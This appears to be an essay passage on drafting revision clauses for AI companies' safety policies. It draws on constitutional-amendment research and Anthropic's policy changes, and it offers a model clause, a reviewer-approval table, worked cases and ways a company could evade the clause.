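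A likely reason is that people who can't amend a constitution replace it. According to Friedman's *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), New Hampshire's 1776 constitution had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years, while its successor, which provided for regular conventions to revise it, is still in force. However, the first one was only meant to last until the war with Britain ended. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton also credit ease of change for the survival of Norway's constitution since 1814.

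This supports giving a safety policy a usable revision clause, since a company that can't amend its policy may scrap it. But these studies measure how long a document lasts, and its promises may not last as long. Friedman cites the same researchers' warning that too much flexibility undermines the idea of a constitution as "a set of stable limits on ordinary politics". By their definition, Anthropic's policy survived version 3.0 because the company followed its own amendment procedure, even though few of its commitments stayed the same.

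Ginsburg and Melton later came to doubt how much the formal rules matter. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. Norway's procedure, for example, looks demanding on paper, yet they consider its constitution easy to change. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2019), Tarabar and Young also note that measures of a procedure's strictness often don't correlate with how frequently countries amend.

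The weak point is Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture. They had no surveys of attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. For the United States, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, the previous constitution is the Articles of Confederation, which Americans never amended. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state, so the score may reflect that rule more than anyone's attitude. Other researchers find that stricter rules reduce amendments, and the question remains open.

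If habits matter as much as Ginsburg and Melton think, the same revision clause will do more to restrain a company that rarely changes its policy than one that issues five versions in six months. A drafter can't write good habits into a policy but can choose what the revision procedure requires, and five of those choices matter most.

### Stating the purpose and the grounds in advance

A policy can state what each safeguard is for, which pressures it must withstand and what evidence would justify dropping it. Reviewers can then compare a later excuse with the original statement. Similarly, Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law requires a statute that lets ministers issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power, and each regulation must cite its legal basis.

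However, nobody can list every good reason for revision in advance. Anthropic didn't foresee how inconclusive its tests would be, so a closed list written in 2023 would probably have omitted that reason. Adding "or other compelling reasons" would allow every request. A drafter can avoid both problems by requiring evidence that the safeguard doesn't serve its stated purpose and by excluding named pressures such as competition. This still rules out cases like Holton's thirsty man, where keeping the commitment has simply become far harder than expected.

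### Making loosening harder than tightening

When wrongly dropping a safeguard does more harm than wrongly keeping one, loosening a commitment should require a stricter procedure than tightening it. Tightening usually costs developers money, so few will do it for convenience, and extra steps would mainly discourage it. Sweden's new rule makes no such distinction, and ConstitutionNet objects that it will make even minor technical changes harder.

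Many revisions strengthen some protections and weaken others, so they can't be classified as a whole. The package that the Riksdag approved in November 2026 created a constitutional right to abortion, but also let the state restrict criminal associations and withdraw citizenship from some people with two nationalities. A safety policy can require a separate decision on each change, and treat a change as loosening if it permits anything the old text forbade.

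A more serious worry is that developers will stop tightening their commitments. Suppose a company thinks a new monitoring tool will probably help but may be useless. If it can adopt the tool in a day but needs months and outside approval to drop it, it may leave the tool out of its policy. It could instead adopt the tool for a one-year trial, after which the requirement lapses unless the company renews it. But a company that labelled every new safeguard a trial would avoid the stricter procedure for dropping safeguards.

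### Barring changes when the commitment is about to apply

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a launch that depended on it. A rule against loosening a commitment that is about to apply would prevent such changes when people are most tempted to make them.

Unfortunately, that is also when they learn most, because engineers can't fully test a model's protections until they have the model. A large developer is nearly always training something, so a strict ban might never lift. And a developer that anticipates the ban can revise early, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

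A better procedure would let the developer change the text at any time but keep the old rule for every model already in training. A change then couldn't help the launch that prompted it, no matter when the developer made it. There could be an exception for changes that almost every reviewer supports, similar to Sweden's five-sixths waiver.

### Delaying changes, except in emergencies

A waiting period before a safeguard is loosened filters out reasons that soon expire, but it can also keep a harmful safeguard in place. The procedure therefore needs a faster route for emergencies, though it is hard to keep that route from becoming the usual one.

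Article 81 of Germany's Basic Law lets the government pass bills without the lower house's approval in certain deadlocks, if the upper house consents. This power expires six months after it first takes effect and can't be renewed under the same chancellor. The government also can't use it to amend the constitution.

Sweden has just created crisis powers of its own. According to the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*, parliament can vote by a qualified majority to give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis, and can revoke them at any time. Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that critics fear a future government could abuse these powers. Revocation helps only if somebody uses it, and in a company the people who would have to end an emergency are often the ones who declared it, so automatic expiry is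 safer.

But the end of a suspension doesn't undo what happened during it. If a developer suspends its security standard for thirty days and trains a model, the model still exists on day 31, and so does any copy that thieves have made. An emergency rule should therefore let a developer switch off a harmful safeguard, but not carry out the dangerous activity that the safeguard was meant to make safe.

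### Keeping a floor that no one can lower

The savings model showed why a fixed minimum can work better than a procedure that judges reasons. The minimum also holds when an argument is good enough to fool the reviewers. But whoever sets it will probably set it low, knowing it can never be reduced, and it may also turn out to be wrong.

A company can also undermine a floor for "dangerous models" by defining a dangerous model as harmless, so the rules that decide which models the floor covers need protection too.

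### A model clause

The following clause combines the five choices. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A company's policy on safeguards against biological weapons could set these terms for revision. The safeguards exist to keep people from using the company's models, or stolen copies of them, to make biological weapons. The company expects pressure to drop them when a competitor is ahead or a launch is due, but neither is a ground for loosening them. A change loosens the policy if it permits anything the policy forbade before. Reinterpreting a rule, moving it to another document, amending the revision clause and ending the policy all count. The company must list and decide each loosening separately, while other changes take effect on publication. It may loosen a rule only if four of six outside reviewers, who serve fixed terms, find that the rule does not serve its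 purpose, and only as far as their finding supports. A loosening takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it with the reviewers' reasons. The old rule still covers models already in training or awaiting release, unless five reviewers agree otherwise. If a safeguard is itself causing serious harm, the company may switch it off at once for up to 30 days, once a year for each safeguard, but may not train or release any model that safeguard protects during that time. No change may let the company release a model covered by the policy if an outside team stole its weights in the latest test.

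Most of the clause's power to distinguish good reasons from bad comes from the reviewers. Suppose each of them would approve eight in ten honest requests and two in ten convenient ones. If they judge independently, requiring several to agree has a large effect:

| Approvals needed | Honest requests approved | Convenient requests approved | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 80% | 20% | 4 |
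| Four of six | 90% | 1.7% | 53 |
| Five of six | 66% | 0.16% | 410 |

Real reviewers won't be fully independent. If all six see only the evidence the company chose, they may all make the same mistake, and in the worst case six reviewers are no better than one.

### Three cases

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that passes a test of biological knowledge. Engineers show that models no more useful than a textbook also pass, and that a better test distinguishes them from dangerous models. The reviewers can repeat the engineers' work, so the request to change the test should succeed. The company then replaces the test after 90 days.

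That is the right decision, but it is slow. At the approval rates above, there is also about a one-in-four chance that exactly four reviewers agree, in which case the new test would apply to later models but not to the harmless one that exposed the flaw.

A rival releases a model without safeguards, and the company asks to drop its own because attackers can now use the rival's model. The clause excludes competition as a ground for revision, so the reviewers refuse. They are clearly right if the company's model is more capable than the rival's or creates a separate danger.

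If the two models are equally useful to an attacker, the company's safeguards may now prevent nothing, yet the clause still makes the company keep them. That decision is wrong when judged on its own, but the careless company can bring the risk back down alone only if the others have kept their safeguards, as in the earlier example of five developers. Someone who thinks a careless company's lead would be catastrophic will still regard keeping the safeguards here as the clause's worst mistake.

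Suppose a launch date arrives before security is ready. The company says its standard was too ambitious and asks for a lower one. It has no evidence that the unfinished measures are useless, so the reviewers should refuse. Even if it persuades four of them, the change takes effect 90 days later and doesn't cover this model. Either way, the launch has to wait, which is the correct result for a standard that works.

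The clause does worse if the missing work hardly matters. Suppose the company has finished everything except one minor measure, which would stop very few thieves and needs another four months. The measure still serves its purpose slightly, so the company can't drop it. A rule that let the company drop safeguards that weren't worth the time and money would handle this case correctly, but it would also invite the company to argue about that tradeoff before every launch.

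### How a determined author could beat the clause

A company could neglect a safeguard until it stopped working, then ask reviewers to remove it. For example, if the company cut its monitoring team to two people, the team would soon catch almost nothing, and the company could truthfully say the requirement was useless. To address this, the revision procedure could borrow a rule from treaty law that bars a party from relying on a change caused by its own breach. Reviewers would need staffing and budget records to apply the rule.

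The protection for models already in training depends on what counts as the same model. A company could stop a training run, wait for the new rule to take effect, and continue from the saved weights under another name. A drafter could prevent this by applying the old rule to anything built from those weights. The company could also leave the wording of a test unchanged but have its staff run it less thoroughly, so that fewer models fell under the policy and its floor. No rule would change, and the reviewers might never hear of it.

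The company could also influence the panel more slowly, through the choice of reviewers. Fixed terms keep the company from dismissing someone who votes against it, but the clause doesn't say who appoints the next reviewer. If the company does, after a few years it could have four members who share its view of the race. Letting the existing reviewers choose their successors would reduce this risk, but a panel that was too lenient, or that refused everything, would then tend to stay that way.

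A company can also stop following the clause. Ending the policy counts as loosening, so the text forbids the board from doing it without approval, but the reviewers cannot stop a board that does it anyway. Stopping the board would require a law, licence or contract that gives the reviewers, or someone else outside the company, the right to block the launch.
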